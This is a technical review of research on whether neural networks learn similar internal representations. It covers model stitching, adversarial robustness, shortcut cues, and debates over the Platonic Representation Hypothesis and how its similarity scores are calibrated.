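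The result for the shortcut sender is the most convincing part because we know independently that the two networks rely on different cues. The rest of the ordering matches what Athanasiadis and colleagues expected, but they acknowledge that they had no independent measure of how similar a SimCLR network ought to be to a supervised one. The ordering adds to the debate about seeds by showing that even networks trained in the same way on the same images ignore somewhat different things.

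The method also sets a demanding standard, because the constructed images begin as noise, and two networks could respond alike to every natural photograph but differently to these. A low score would then mean that the networks have different invariances, which may hardly matter in ordinary use. The method is also less reliable on ImageNet images. When Athanasiadis and colleagues joined a network to itself and gave one half the photographs and the other half the constructed images, the labels and the images diverged noticeably from the early or middle layers onwards.

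An ordinary stitching layer can easily learn a shortcut of its own. In a further experiment, Athanasiadis and colleagues joined a sender trained on ten ImageNet classes to the CIFAR-10 receiver, and trained the stitching layer on images with the telltale pixel. Neither network had seen such pixels in training. They then swapped the pixels between classes in the test images. Under ordinary stitching, agreement with the receiver fell, so the stitching layer had been using the pixels. Invariance-aware stitching greatly reduced this effect and often removed it. The effect also appeared, to a smaller extent, when the two networks differed only in their seed, so ordinary stitching scores can be somewhat too high even for such closely matched pairs.

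### When a join fails

Balogh and Jelasity suggest that a failed join is clearer evidence than a successful one, since they still regard task-loss matching as a suitable way to show that two representations are not similar. The method finds a working map so easily that it should fail only when there is little usable information to map.

A successful join shows that a map between the two representations exists, but a join can fail even when a map exists, because training may not find it. Mai and colleagues more than doubled the accuracy of one early join just by training the stitching layer differently. Smith and colleagues tested clustered noise with a VGG19 receiver. For one receiver that gave poor results, accuracy ranged from 40% to 80% depending on the stitching layer's starting weights. In one of the ImageNet checks by Athanasiadis and colleagues, training failed to find a good map even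 when the sender and receiver were the same transformer, where leaving the activations unchanged would have worked perfectly.

A good map may also exist outside the family that the stitching layer allows. Almudévar and Ortega prove that their measure of representational similarity never falls when the family of maps grows. In their comparisons, unrestricted linear maps plus a constant always explained more than rotations with uniform scaling, which explained more than rotations alone. Two representations that can't be stitched well with a linear layer may therefore still be stitched well with a nonlinear one.

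Finally, a join may fail because the sender is worse at the task. The Stylized network reached 49.17% when joined to the ImageNet receiver, compared with the receiver's own 76.13%. But it scored 56.18% on its own stylized images, so most of the gap existed before the join. Smith and colleagues attribute the failure to this difference in performance, not to a conflict between shape and texture.

Researchers can test some of these explanations. If joining the receiver to itself also fails, the training of the stitching layer is at fault. If a linear probe of the sender does badly near the output, the sender may lack the necessary information. A failure is most informative when both networks do well on the same task, both self-joins succeed, and several starting points and training methods give the same poor result.

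## Which successful networks the claim covers

The claim that all successful networks learn similar representations goes far beyond the networks that Bansal and colleagues tested. Getting from their results to the claim takes three premises:

- Sampling: the networks in the experiments represent all successful networks.
- Success: a network is successful if it is accurate on new examples from the distribution it trained on.
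- Similarity: two networks have similar representations if the stitching penalty between them is low.

The similarity premise holds only in a limited sense, because a low stitching penalty doesn't show that two networks use the same cues. The premises about sampling and success have separate problems.

### Typical networks and all networks

The Anna Karenina scenario in the 2021 paper covers all successful networks, so it would be refuted by a single accurate network whose internal representations are incompatible with those of the others. The paper's conjecture about SGD is weaker. It covers only typical pairs of networks trained in the same way, so some exceptions would not refute it.

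Taken literally, the strong claim is false for linear stitching. In the earlier example, a sender classifies every picture correctly by multiplying two numbers, and no linear stitching layer can turn those numbers into something a simple receiver can use. Such a network is easy to design, though training might not produce it.

Braun and colleagues show that a network with two linear layers can reach the lowest possible training error with almost any representation. Such a network computes *W*₂*W*₁*x*, and its representation of an input *x* is *W*₁*x*. The researchers worked out every solution with that error. In one, the activations for a set of items form the shape of an elephant.

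They did much the same with a nonlinear network of 1,024 hidden neurons trained on handwritten digits. They changed its activations for 1,024 training images until the activations together looked like a picture of two elephants. The network still predicted the same class for every image in the training set.

The linear networks would still pass a stitching test, however. Suppose networks *A* and *B* give the same outputs, and use the stitching matrix

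$$M = (W_2^{A})^{+}\, W_2^{B}$$

where ⁺ marks the pseudoinverse, the nearest thing to an inverse that every matrix has. This matrix computes *B*'s output and then finds activations from which *A*'s last layer produces the same output. The penalty is therefore zero, whatever the two representations look like. The elephant is a counterexample if "similar" means alike in geometry, but not if it means interchangeable for the task.

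*Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (2025) shows that in deep linear networks, almost all the solutions with the lowest loss have representations whose geometry doesn't match that of another network, but SGD finds the ones that match perfectly. In this simple model, then, the similarity comes from the training rather than from the networks' success.

If the same is true of real networks, it matters which kinds of training the experiments covered. Bansal and colleagues tested only image classifiers, and mostly trained them with standard recipes. They suggest testing adversarially trained networks and also language models, because language tasks tend to vary more than vision tasks.

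Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, stitched together small language models that differed in their activation function. Some used GeLU, a common choice, and others used SoLU, designed to make neurons easier to interpret. Earlier tests had found that models with the two functions perform about equally well. But with a linear stitching layer, the loss was consistently higher when a SoLU model fed into a GeLU model than the other way round.

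Both joins also had a higher loss than a GeLU model joined to itself, so the difficulty of training a stitching layer doesn't explain the whole increase in loss. Brown and colleagues suggest that SoLU reduces how much a layer can represent, much as having fewer channels does. These models had only three or four layers, so the result may not hold for large ones.

### Steering SGD to a bad solution

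The typical outcome of SGD also depends on where training starts. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) deliberately started SGD from a bad initialization. They made several copies of each training image, set randomly chosen pixels in each copy to zero and gave every copy a random label. After training a network to fit these labels, they trained it again on the original images with the correct labels.

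This network fit all the training images perfectly, as did one that started from ordinary random weights. The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, trained with plain SGD and some common additions. Data augmentation means training on randomly cropped and mirrored images, a weight penalty discourages large weights, and momentum carries part of each training step over to the next.

| Training method | Random start | Start from random labels |
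|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With weight penalty | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With augmentation and weight penalty | 94.7% | 94.2% |

With plain SGD, the bad start lowered accuracy by almost 29 points, and by as much as 40 points on CIFAR-100. Combining any two of the three additions was enough to remove the effect.

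The network with 56.0% accuracy is successful if success means fitting the training data, but not if it means classifying new images well. It is therefore not a counterexample to the Anna Karenina scenario, which allows unsuccessful networks to differ. Bansal and colleagues cite this work to show that solutions can have very different properties, but did not stitch such networks.

A network like this would probably be a poor sender. Training on the correct labels moved its weights by only about a fifth of their overall size, so they stayed close to those of the network that had fitted random labels. In the 2021 experiments, a sender trained on fully random labels failed.

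The results also complicate the idea that a bias of SGD makes networks compatible. Plain SGD stayed near its bad starting point, while augmentation, the weight penalty and momentum each helped it move away. If compatible representations depend on the same factors, they result from the whole training recipe and the usual random start, not just SGD.

### Equal scores and different strategies

Test accuracy is a better standard of success than training accuracy, but networks can meet it in different ways. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuned the language model BERT 100 times on MNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. The task is to predict whether the first sentence implies the second. The runs differed only in the random seed, which set the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier.

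Accuracy on new MNLI pairs was between 83.6% and 84.8% in every run. But when the second sentence swapped the subject and object of the first, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". The worst networks seem to have learned to assume the first sentence implies the second whenever the two contain the same words, a shortcut that lowers their accuracy on MNLI only slightly.

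*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal and colleagues, 2022) found that these networks form two groups in weight space. The loss on ordinary MNLI pairs stays low along the straight line between two networks in the same group, but rises to a barrier between networks in different groups. Neuron order doesn't seem to be the cause, because the standard matching method left every neuron in its place, as expected for networks that all started from the same pretrained BERT.

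The groups also don't seem to result from too little training. On a second task, recognising paraphrases, Juneja and colleagues found similar groups, and networks well inside a group moved closer to its centre as training continued. The two groups differ somewhat in MNLI accuracy, so they are not equally successful, but the whole range is only 1.2 points.

Each group's strategy works better on some sentence pairs. The larger group relies more on syntax and does better when the subject and object swap places. But it tends to treat a sentence as implying every clause it contains, so "If the dog barked, the cat ran" would imply "The dog barked". The smaller group, which relies on shared words, tends to do better on such pairs.

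Brown and colleagues joined these networks to one another without a stitching layer. They used the ten best and the ten worst at the word-overlap test, and measured the joined networks' accuracy on ordinary MNLI pairs. Joining any two networks at an early layer hardly lowered accuracy. When more than 75% of the layers came from the sender (the network supplying the early layers), joins between the two groups lowered accuracy significantly, while joins within a group still hardly lowered it.

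The networks therefore share their early features and differ mainly in the last quarter of their layers. The shared features may come from the pretrained BERT. A trained stitching layer, which Brown and colleagues did not try, might hide the late difference, because near the output it has to do little more than map each class to the activations the receiving network uses for that class.

The joins within groups are a problem for the Anna Karenina scenario. Tolstoy wrote that each unhappy family is unhappy in its own way, but the networks that failed the word-overlap test were also easy to join to one another. Networks can be alike because they share a fault, so similarity isn't necessarily a result of success.

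### A planted cue

*Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues, 2022) studies image classifiers that rely on different cues. It defines two networks as mechanistically similar if both are unaffected by the same kinds of change to the input. For example, two networks are dissimilar if changing the background affects only one of them and changing the object's shape affects only the other.

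One experiment produced dissimilar networks by adding a 3 × 3 pixel box to CIFAR-10 images, in a position that depended on the class. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained on ordinary images ignored it. Curved paths of low loss connect the two kinds of network, but straight ones do not, even after the neurons are reordered.

Lubana and colleagues conjecture that two networks must be mechanistically dissimilar if no straight low-loss path connects them, even after accounting for reordered neurons and other symmetries. If they are right, networks of ordinary width that differ only in their seed may often be dissimilar too, unless a suitable reordering exists and the search missed it.

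Another of their experiments produced two networks that are about equally accurate on ordinary images. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with the box in 60% of the images, then fine-tuned them on 2,500 images without boxes. One version used ordinary fine-tuning with a small learning rate. The other used their own method, which pushes the network across a loss barrier and encourages it to respond the same way whether or not the box is present. The table gives each version's test accuracy.

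| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | New method |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.8% | 74.1% |
| Box in the position for the correct class | 98.7% | 71.5% |
| Box in a random position | 17.5% | 73.4% |
| Same box, but a different picture | 90.1% | 8.8% |

In the last row, the correct answer is the class the box indicates. The network with ordinary fine-tuning classifies by the box even when the picture shows something else, while the other network classifies by the picture. A test on ordinary images would show almost no difference between them.

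Accuracy on one test set is therefore too weak a standard if "similar representations" means that networks rely on the same features. Lubana and colleagues did not stitch these networks, but ordinary stitching might also have missed the difference. It missed a similar one at the deep layers when Athanasiadis and colleagues tested the sender with the coloured-pixel shortcut.

### Adversarially trained networks

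A stricter standard of success would require networks to stay accurate when someone alters an image slightly to mislead them. Adversarial training aims to produce such "robust" networks. Jones and colleagues proposed in 2022 that robust networks learn similar representations whatever their architecture or starting weights, even though ordinary networks do not.

Balogh and Jelasity (2023), in *On the Functional Similarity of Robust and Non-Robust Neural Representations*, stitched together robust and ordinary ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. When they trained the stitching layer on ordinary images, accuracy on such images stayed high at every stitching point, whichever network came first. The two kinds of network are therefore compatible by the standard of the 2021 experiments.

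Robust accuracy, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly under attack, was much harder to preserve. With an ordinary sender, it disappeared after the first few layers. With a robust sender and an ordinary receiver, it survived only at the last layers. Joins in the first half of the network also destroyed robustness when both networks were robust, and even joining a robust network to itself reduced it significantly. So some of the loss must come from the stitching layer.

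To correct for this, Balogh and Jelasity trained the stitching layer on attacked images. Two robust networks joined this way kept both kinds of accuracy, but joins between robust and ordinary networks generally still lost their robustness. The main exception was joins near the output with a robust sender, where the activations are already clustered by class and easy to match. So whether a robust and an ordinary network are compatible depends on which kind of accuracy the stitched model has to keep.

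Even on ordinary images, the invariance-aware test by Athanasiadis and colleagues showed hidden differences between robust and ordinary networks. Two robust networks agreed more closely than two ordinary ones, and this also held for VGG-16, vision transformers and networks trained on ImageNet-100.

*Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) gives similar evidence for different architectures. On CIFAR-10, ordinary ResNets were invariant to many of the same input changes. After adversarial training, ResNet and VGG networks also shared many invariances just before the output. An adversarially trained network and an ordinary one shared fewer.

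Invariance-aware stitching might favour robust senders, because the images built to match their activations are easier to recognise. In *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025) built such images by altering photographs of other classes. The images matched to a robust network contained recognisable parts of the target photograph, while those matched to an ordinary network still looked like the starting photograph. But recognisable images should also help an ordinary receiver, and robust senders still agreed better with robust receivers than with ordinary ones. Image quality is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

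### Whether a stricter standard makes the claim truer

Klabunde and colleagues tested the proposal by Jones and colleagues on networks with several levels of robustness, trained on CIFAR-10, ImageNet or a 100-class subset of ImageNet. On ordinary images, the share of identical answers fell as robustness rose, whereas it should have risen if robust networks were all alike.

On ImageNet, the representations just before the final classifier became more alike as robustness increased, according to CKA and three other measures. On the other two datasets, only one of the four measures correlated significantly with robustness. The increase in similarity was clearest for the specially built images, where it appeared on all three datasets. Robust networks therefore converge more reliably in which features they use than in the overall geometry of their representations.

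Some of the disagreement between robust networks probably reflects their lower accuracy, since they make more mistakes on ordinary images and those mistakes can differ. Their final classifiers also contributed. When Klabunde and colleagues replaced these with newly trained linear classifiers in the most robust ImageNet networks, accuracy fell but most pairs agreed more often, even compared with ordinary networks.

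The linear networks of Braun and colleagues suggest why robustness might make networks alike in some ways and not in others. Random noise in the input raises the expected error by an amount proportional to

$$\lVert W_2W_1\rVert_F^2$$

This quantity depends only on the product of the two layers, which is the function the network computes. Minimising the quantity determines the network's response to every input, including inputs unlike the training data, but barely constrains the representation.

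Noise in the weights is different. With suitably scaled noise, the part of the error that depends on the choice of solution is proportional to

$$\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2 + \lVert W_2\rVert_F^2$$

where *X* holds the training inputs. This depends on how the network divides the work between its layers, and minimising it fixes the geometry of the representation completely. For example, a network with one neuron per layer can multiply its input by 4 using weights of 1 and 4 or weights of 2 and 2. Noise in the input affects both versions equally. Small noise in the weights causes an average squared error proportional to 1² + 4² = 17 in the first version and 2² + 2² = 8 in the second.

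Adversarial training protects against changes to the input, which may be why robust networks converge more in their response to unusual images than in their geometry. The comparison is loose, because adversarial changes aren't random and real networks aren't linear. But it suggests that tolerance to noise in the weights would be a better standard for finding networks with similar geometry.

Requiring better generalisation might not narrow the range of representations. Braun and colleagues also looked for the solutions with the lowest error on a second, unseen dataset, and found that these still allow almost any representation. The BERT networks pose a different problem, because a test of word order and a test of clauses would select different groups as successful.

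Adversarial robustness is the stricter standard with the best evidence that it makes networks more alike. But it usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and it excludes the ordinary classifiers whose similarity Bansal and colleagues set out to explain. Choosing a standard because the networks that meet it are similar would also make the claim true by definition.

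## Whether networks become more alike as they improve

One can also ask whether networks keep becoming more alike as they improve, without fixing one standard of success. The claim that they do could be true without all successful networks being compatible, and vice versa. Suppose any two image classifiers with at least 90% accuracy could be joined with a penalty of 2 points, whether their accuracy was 90% or 99%. They would all be compatible, but the better ones would be no more alike. Or a similarity score might rise steadily with accuracy but still be too low, even among the best networks, for one to use another's early layers.

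The 2021 experiments mainly tested compatibility, and most of them joined networks of similar accuracy. When Bansal and colleagues varied the amount of data, the training time and the width, they tested whether a better network's early layers help a weaker one. A test of whether networks become more alike as they improve would join two networks trained on 5,000 images to each other, then two trained on 25,000, and check whether the penalty shrinks. Even so, *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) cites the 2021 paper as evidence that representations become more aligned as data, network size and the variety of tasks grow.

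### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about a trend. It argues that networks trained with different objectives and on different kinds of data, such as images and text, are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In this analogy, the training data are the shadows, and a good enough network learns something about the world that produced them.

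Huh and colleagues build their hypothesis on the Anna Karenina scenario and add that the shared representation reflects the statistics of the world that produced the data. This second claim goes beyond the 2021 paper.

"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" cites stitching results as evidence that different networks can have aligned representations. It cites 2021 work that stitched self-supervised networks to supervised ones, and other work in which a single linear map connected a vision network to a language model, which could then caption images and answer questions about them. It also says that Lenc and Vedaldi aligned an ImageNet network with a Places network while keeping good performance. Performance did stay good when the networks were joined at early layers, but joining them at the fifth layer lost much of the accuracy.

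Their own measurements use mutual nearest-neighbour overlap instead of stitching. Give two networks *A* and *B* the same *n* inputs. For each input *i*, let *N*_A(*i*) be the *k* other inputs whose representations in *A* lie closest to its own, and define *N*_B(*i*) in the same way. The score is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

With *k* = 10, a photograph whose two lists have three pictures in common contributes 0.3. The score is 1 if the two lists match for every photograph, and it doesn't take the distances themselves into account. Huh and colleagues compare a vision network with a language model by giving the vision network images and the language model their captions.

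Huh and colleagues grouped 78 vision networks by how many tasks in a varied benchmark each could solve, and measured the overlap between networks within each group. The groups that solved more tasks had more overlap. They sum this up as "all strong models are alike, each weak model is weak in its own way". The 78 included networks with random weights, which probably fell into the weakest groups and strengthened the trend. Strong networks may also be alike because they share training methods.

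Another experiment compared language models with vision networks on captioned images from Wikipedia. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision networks, but the alignment score reached only 0.16. Huh and colleagues leave open whether this reflects strong alignment obscured by noise or poor alignment with major differences left to explain.

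### Why networks might converge

Huh and colleagues offer three compatible explanations. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so training on more tasks leaves fewer options. Larger networks are more likely to be able to reach the best representation, if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which may keep a large network from using its spare capacity to learn an unusual one.

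The argument about tasks is incomplete because demanding tasks may determine what a network computes without determining the geometry of its representations, as in the linear networks studied by Braun and colleagues.

Huh and colleagues also describe an idealised world in which convergence follows mathematically. The world is a sequence of events, and each kind of data records every event in its own way, with one observation per event. A contrastive network learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs drawn at random. Under mild conditions, the best such network *f* satisfies

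$$f(a)\cdot f(b)=\log\frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)}+c$$

where *P*(*a*, *b*) is the probability that a nearby pair consists of *a* and *b*, and *c* is a constant. If *a* and *b* each make up 10% of observations, chance alone would give this pair a probability of 1%. If the actual figure is 4%, the logarithm is log 4, or about 1.39. These probabilities are the same whether one records the events as pictures or as words, so a vision network and a language network would end up with the same table of dot products, apart from the constant.

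Real observations don't match events one to one. A caption leaves out most of what is in a picture, and no picture shows "I believe in the freedom of speech", one of the paper's examples. Huh and colleagues accept that two networks cannot fully converge if their data contain different information. They also found that more detailed captions increased the overlap, as the argument implies.

### Similarity by chance

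A similarity score can be above zero even when two representations are unrelated. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) shuffle the data so that each image is paired with a random caption, then measure the similarity that remains, which is due to chance.

The chance level for neighbour overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1), regardless of the number of neurons. After shuffling, each of an input's *k* neighbours in one network has this probability of being among its *k* neighbours in the other, so the average score equals that probability. With *k* = 10 and *n* = 1,024, it is 10/1,023, or about 0.0098.

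The chance level for CKA is on the order of *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of neurons and *n* is the number of inputs. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) show in *From Plato to Aristotle* that if the activations of both networks vary equally in *d* independent directions, CKA after shuffling averages exactly *d*/(*n* − 1). With 1,024 inputs, that is about 0.10 for 100 directions and 0.49 for 500. A wider network can therefore get a much higher CKA without being any more similar to the other network.

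Depth has a similar effect. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks give 144 scores, and two 32-layer networks give 1,024. The highest of many chance scores is usually higher than the highest of a few. Larger networks tend to be both wider and deeper, so raw scores can rise with size for both reasons.

To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the inputs many times, applying the same shuffle to all layers, and record the highest score each time. They set a threshold τ that only about 5% of these scores exceed. If *s* is the highest score on the correctly paired data, the calibrated score is

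$$\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

For example, a raw score of 0.30 with a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.125, while a perfect score of 1 stays at 1.

Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images as in the original study. It reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another measure of overall geometry, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. After calibration, networks also showed no agreement on the distances between close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, named after Plato's student, that networks converge only on which inputs are neighbours.

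*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy, 2026) suggests why networks might agree on which inputs are neighbours even when their overall geometry differs. In its model, every input has a short list of attributes, such as "red" and "round", that is the same for all networks. Each network assigns every attribute a direction and a strength, which vary between networks, and adds some noise. Inputs that share many attributes are therefore neighbours in any good network, but the distance between them depends on the network. In support, the paper reports that features extracted with sparse autoencoders often matched better between vision and language models than the original activations did.

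They also dispute that the effect of width is due only to chance. A wider network can keep its attribute directions closer to perpendicular, so the attributes interfere less with one another and the networks may really become more alike. This is a reasonable objection to treating all similarity between wide networks as false, but it doesn't undermine the correction. Shuffling breaks the link between the two networks' attributes, so similarity based on shared attributes should still exceed the shuffled scores.

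### Larger collections of images

Even the trend in neighbour overlap may reflect agreement only on broad categories. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with more images to choose neighbours from. The overlap in ten nearest neighbours between the vision network DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 with 1,024 captioned images to 0.008 with 15 million.

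In a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a picture of a car may be the only other car. In a large one, the vision network's nearest neighbour can be a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption that names the same model of car. When Koepke and colleagues set the number of neighbours to 1% of the collection, whatever its size, the overlap stayed stable. They conclude that vision and language models represent broad categories similarly but organise the details differently.

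Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models had much higher overlaps, between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Most stitching experiments use pairs more like these, so the sharp drop in overlap between image and text networks is weak evidence against similarity among image classifiers.

Koepke and colleagues also checked whether the trend continued in newer language models. It did not continue on four tests of reasoning and knowledge, where the line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' overlap with DINOv2 less accurately than the newer models' average would have. The trend partly continued on two benchmarks closer to ordinary text prediction. The researchers kept the vision network fixed, so these results don't show what happens when both networks improve together.

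When Shi and colleagues ran a similar test, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. For pairs of vision networks, the median slope implies a fall to about two-fifths of the starting value. The overlap hardly changed for language models that differed only in their seed. Shi and colleagues attribute the collapse at least partly to scale, since the ten nearest neighbours lie closer in a larger collection. This mostly agrees with Koepke and colleagues, who also describe the score as a finer test when the collection is larger.

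### Structure or geometry

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) objected that the "Aristotelian" comparison changes two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and measures only which inputs are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. Separating these differences required a global measure that ignores distances.

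They used the minimum spanning tree, the set of *n* − 1 links that connects all *n* inputs with the smallest total length. Their score is the proportion of links that two networks' trees share. After calibration, the score generally rose with model size, as neighbour overlap did. You and colleagues conclude that networks converge on structure at both scales, but much less on geometry.

To test geometry, they gave each shared link or pair of neighbours a weight that depends on how well the two networks agree on its length:

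$$w=\exp\left(-\frac{|\log D_A-\log D_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

Here *D*_A and *D*_B are the rescaled lengths in the two networks, and τ sets the tolerance. The trend flattened as the tolerance shrank. But with the "moderate" setting of τ = 0.01, a 10% difference in length gives a weight of about 0.00007. Scores must fall towards zero under such a strict rule, so the flattening is only limited evidence that the geometry isn't converging.

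Shi and colleagues replied in October with a different criticism. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. In the vision and language models they studied, these links made up about 88% of those shared by two trees. The supposedly global score therefore mostly measures neighbour overlap with *k* = 1. Two trees shared the remaining links more often than chance predicts, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that this sharing increases with model size.

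### Can the correction remove a real trend?

Shi and colleagues also argue that the "Aristotelian" correction could itself have removed the global trend. The layers with the highest chance level determine the threshold, and these may not be the layers with the highest score. Suppose a small model has a highest CKA of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and a larger model has a highest CKA of 0.36 and a threshold of 0.20. The raw score rises, but the calibrated score falls from 0.22 to 0.20. Neighbour overlap avoids this problem because its chance level is the same for all layers.

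The trend within four families of language models was measured as the rank correlation between CKA and model size, averaged over vision networks. A value of 1 means that each model has a higher CKA than every smaller one in its family.

| Language models | Raw CKA | Calibrated CKA |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

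When they instead fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or end of the network, the calibrated trend kept its sign in all four families. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

This is a good reason not to treat the global trend as refuted, but the evidence for it is also weak. The LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA families have only three sizes each, too few for a statistically significant trend. Calibrating each pair of layers separately before taking the maximum should have solved the problem. Shi and colleagues predicted that this would preserve the LLaMA-1 trend, but the trend reversed again, to −0.88.

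The trend in neighbour overlap is also sensitive to how a few extreme activations are treated. Huh and colleagues limit these activations before scaling every representation to the same length. With this preprocessing, the trend at the middle layer of the BLOOMZ models was 0.84, but it was −0.92 when Shi and colleagues only scaled the representations. A single score is therefore not enough to support a conclusion about the trend.

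### From agreement to reality

Even if capable networks do become more alike, it would not follow that they are converging on reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) bases this objection on what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. If a pattern of activity occurs for dogs, and also for horses in poor light, it could represent "dog" or "dog or badly lit horse". Two networks may respond in exactly the same way to every picture, but their agreement doesn't determine what the pattern represents or which responses are errors.

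Landau and Keren suggest that the answer depends on function, including what later parts of the system do with the activations. Stitching comes closer to testing this than neighbour overlap does, because it checks whether the receiver's late layers can use the sender's activations. But late layers trained on digits also gave the required answers for plain patches of colour, so late layers can use activations that don't have the same meaning as the ones they were trained on.

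*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises a different objection, that representations cannot converge to a statistical model of reality because such a model is not itself a representation. Huh and colleagues have a partial answer. In their idealised world, the target is a table of dot products, which a representation can match exactly, but this assumes one observation per event.

Networks can also agree for more ordinary reasons. They often learn from overlapping internet data, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that researchers' shared habits and hardware may lead to similar designs. Networks can even agree because they have the same fault, as the BERT models that relied on word overlap did.

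### What a trend would mean for stitching

If the overall geometry of networks' representations converged, the networks should become easier to stitch together. The bound that Insulla and colleagues proved would tighten, provided the receiver's late layers didn't also magnify differences more. Stitching could also become easier without this convergence, so a flat trend in CKA would not rule out a falling stitching penalty.

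Convergence of neighbours alone gives no such guarantee for a linear stitching layer. Suppose the sender places pictures along a straight line, while the receiver places them in the same order along a half-circle, spaced by angle. Both networks then have the same lists of neighbours and the same minimum spanning tree. Suppose also that the receiver's late layers put the highest points, which are the middle half of the arc, into one class and the rest into another. A linear map from the sender can only make height rise or fall steadily along the line, so it can split the pictures at only one point. Even the best split misclassifies a quarter of them, a penalty of 25 points despite the perfect overlap in neighbours.

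Stitching can also succeed when two networks' representations share few close neighbours. If the clustering account of Smith and colleagues is right, sharing broad categories might be enough for many stitches at late layers to work, even if the finer details never converge.

Some theory predicts that networks will be compatible even if they don't become more alike as they improve. *Ventriloquist LLMs* (2026) cites a 2020 result that, for a broad class of models, representations learned with the same data and architecture differ approximately by an invertible linear map. A linear stitching layer could undo that difference whether the two networks were excellent or only fairly good.

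No one appears to have systematically measured how the stitching penalty changes with capability. Mai and colleagues joined strong vision networks but did not compare pairs at increasing levels of ability. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* joined language models of different sizes, but its purpose was to reuse features. The closest result may come from Csiszárik and colleagues, who found that stitched ResNet-20 networks kept more of their accuracy as both networks became wider. They varied only width, so the result may not apply to improvements from more data or longer training.

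A proper test would stitch together pairs of equally accurate networks, at many levels of accuracy. The raw penalty would be misleading because a weak receiver has less accuracy to lose. With ten equally common classes, a receiver with 40% error can lose only 50 points before it does no better than guessing, while one with 5% error can lose 85. Dividing the penalty by this margin would make the levels easier to compare.

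Stitching comparisons would also have to control for width, as CKA comparisons must. A linear stitching layer between two 256-channel layers has 16 times as many weights as one between two 64-channel layers, so wider networks might seem more compatible partly because the stitching layer is more flexible. Stitching each network to itself and to an untrained sender of the same width would help separate this effect from a real increase in similarity.
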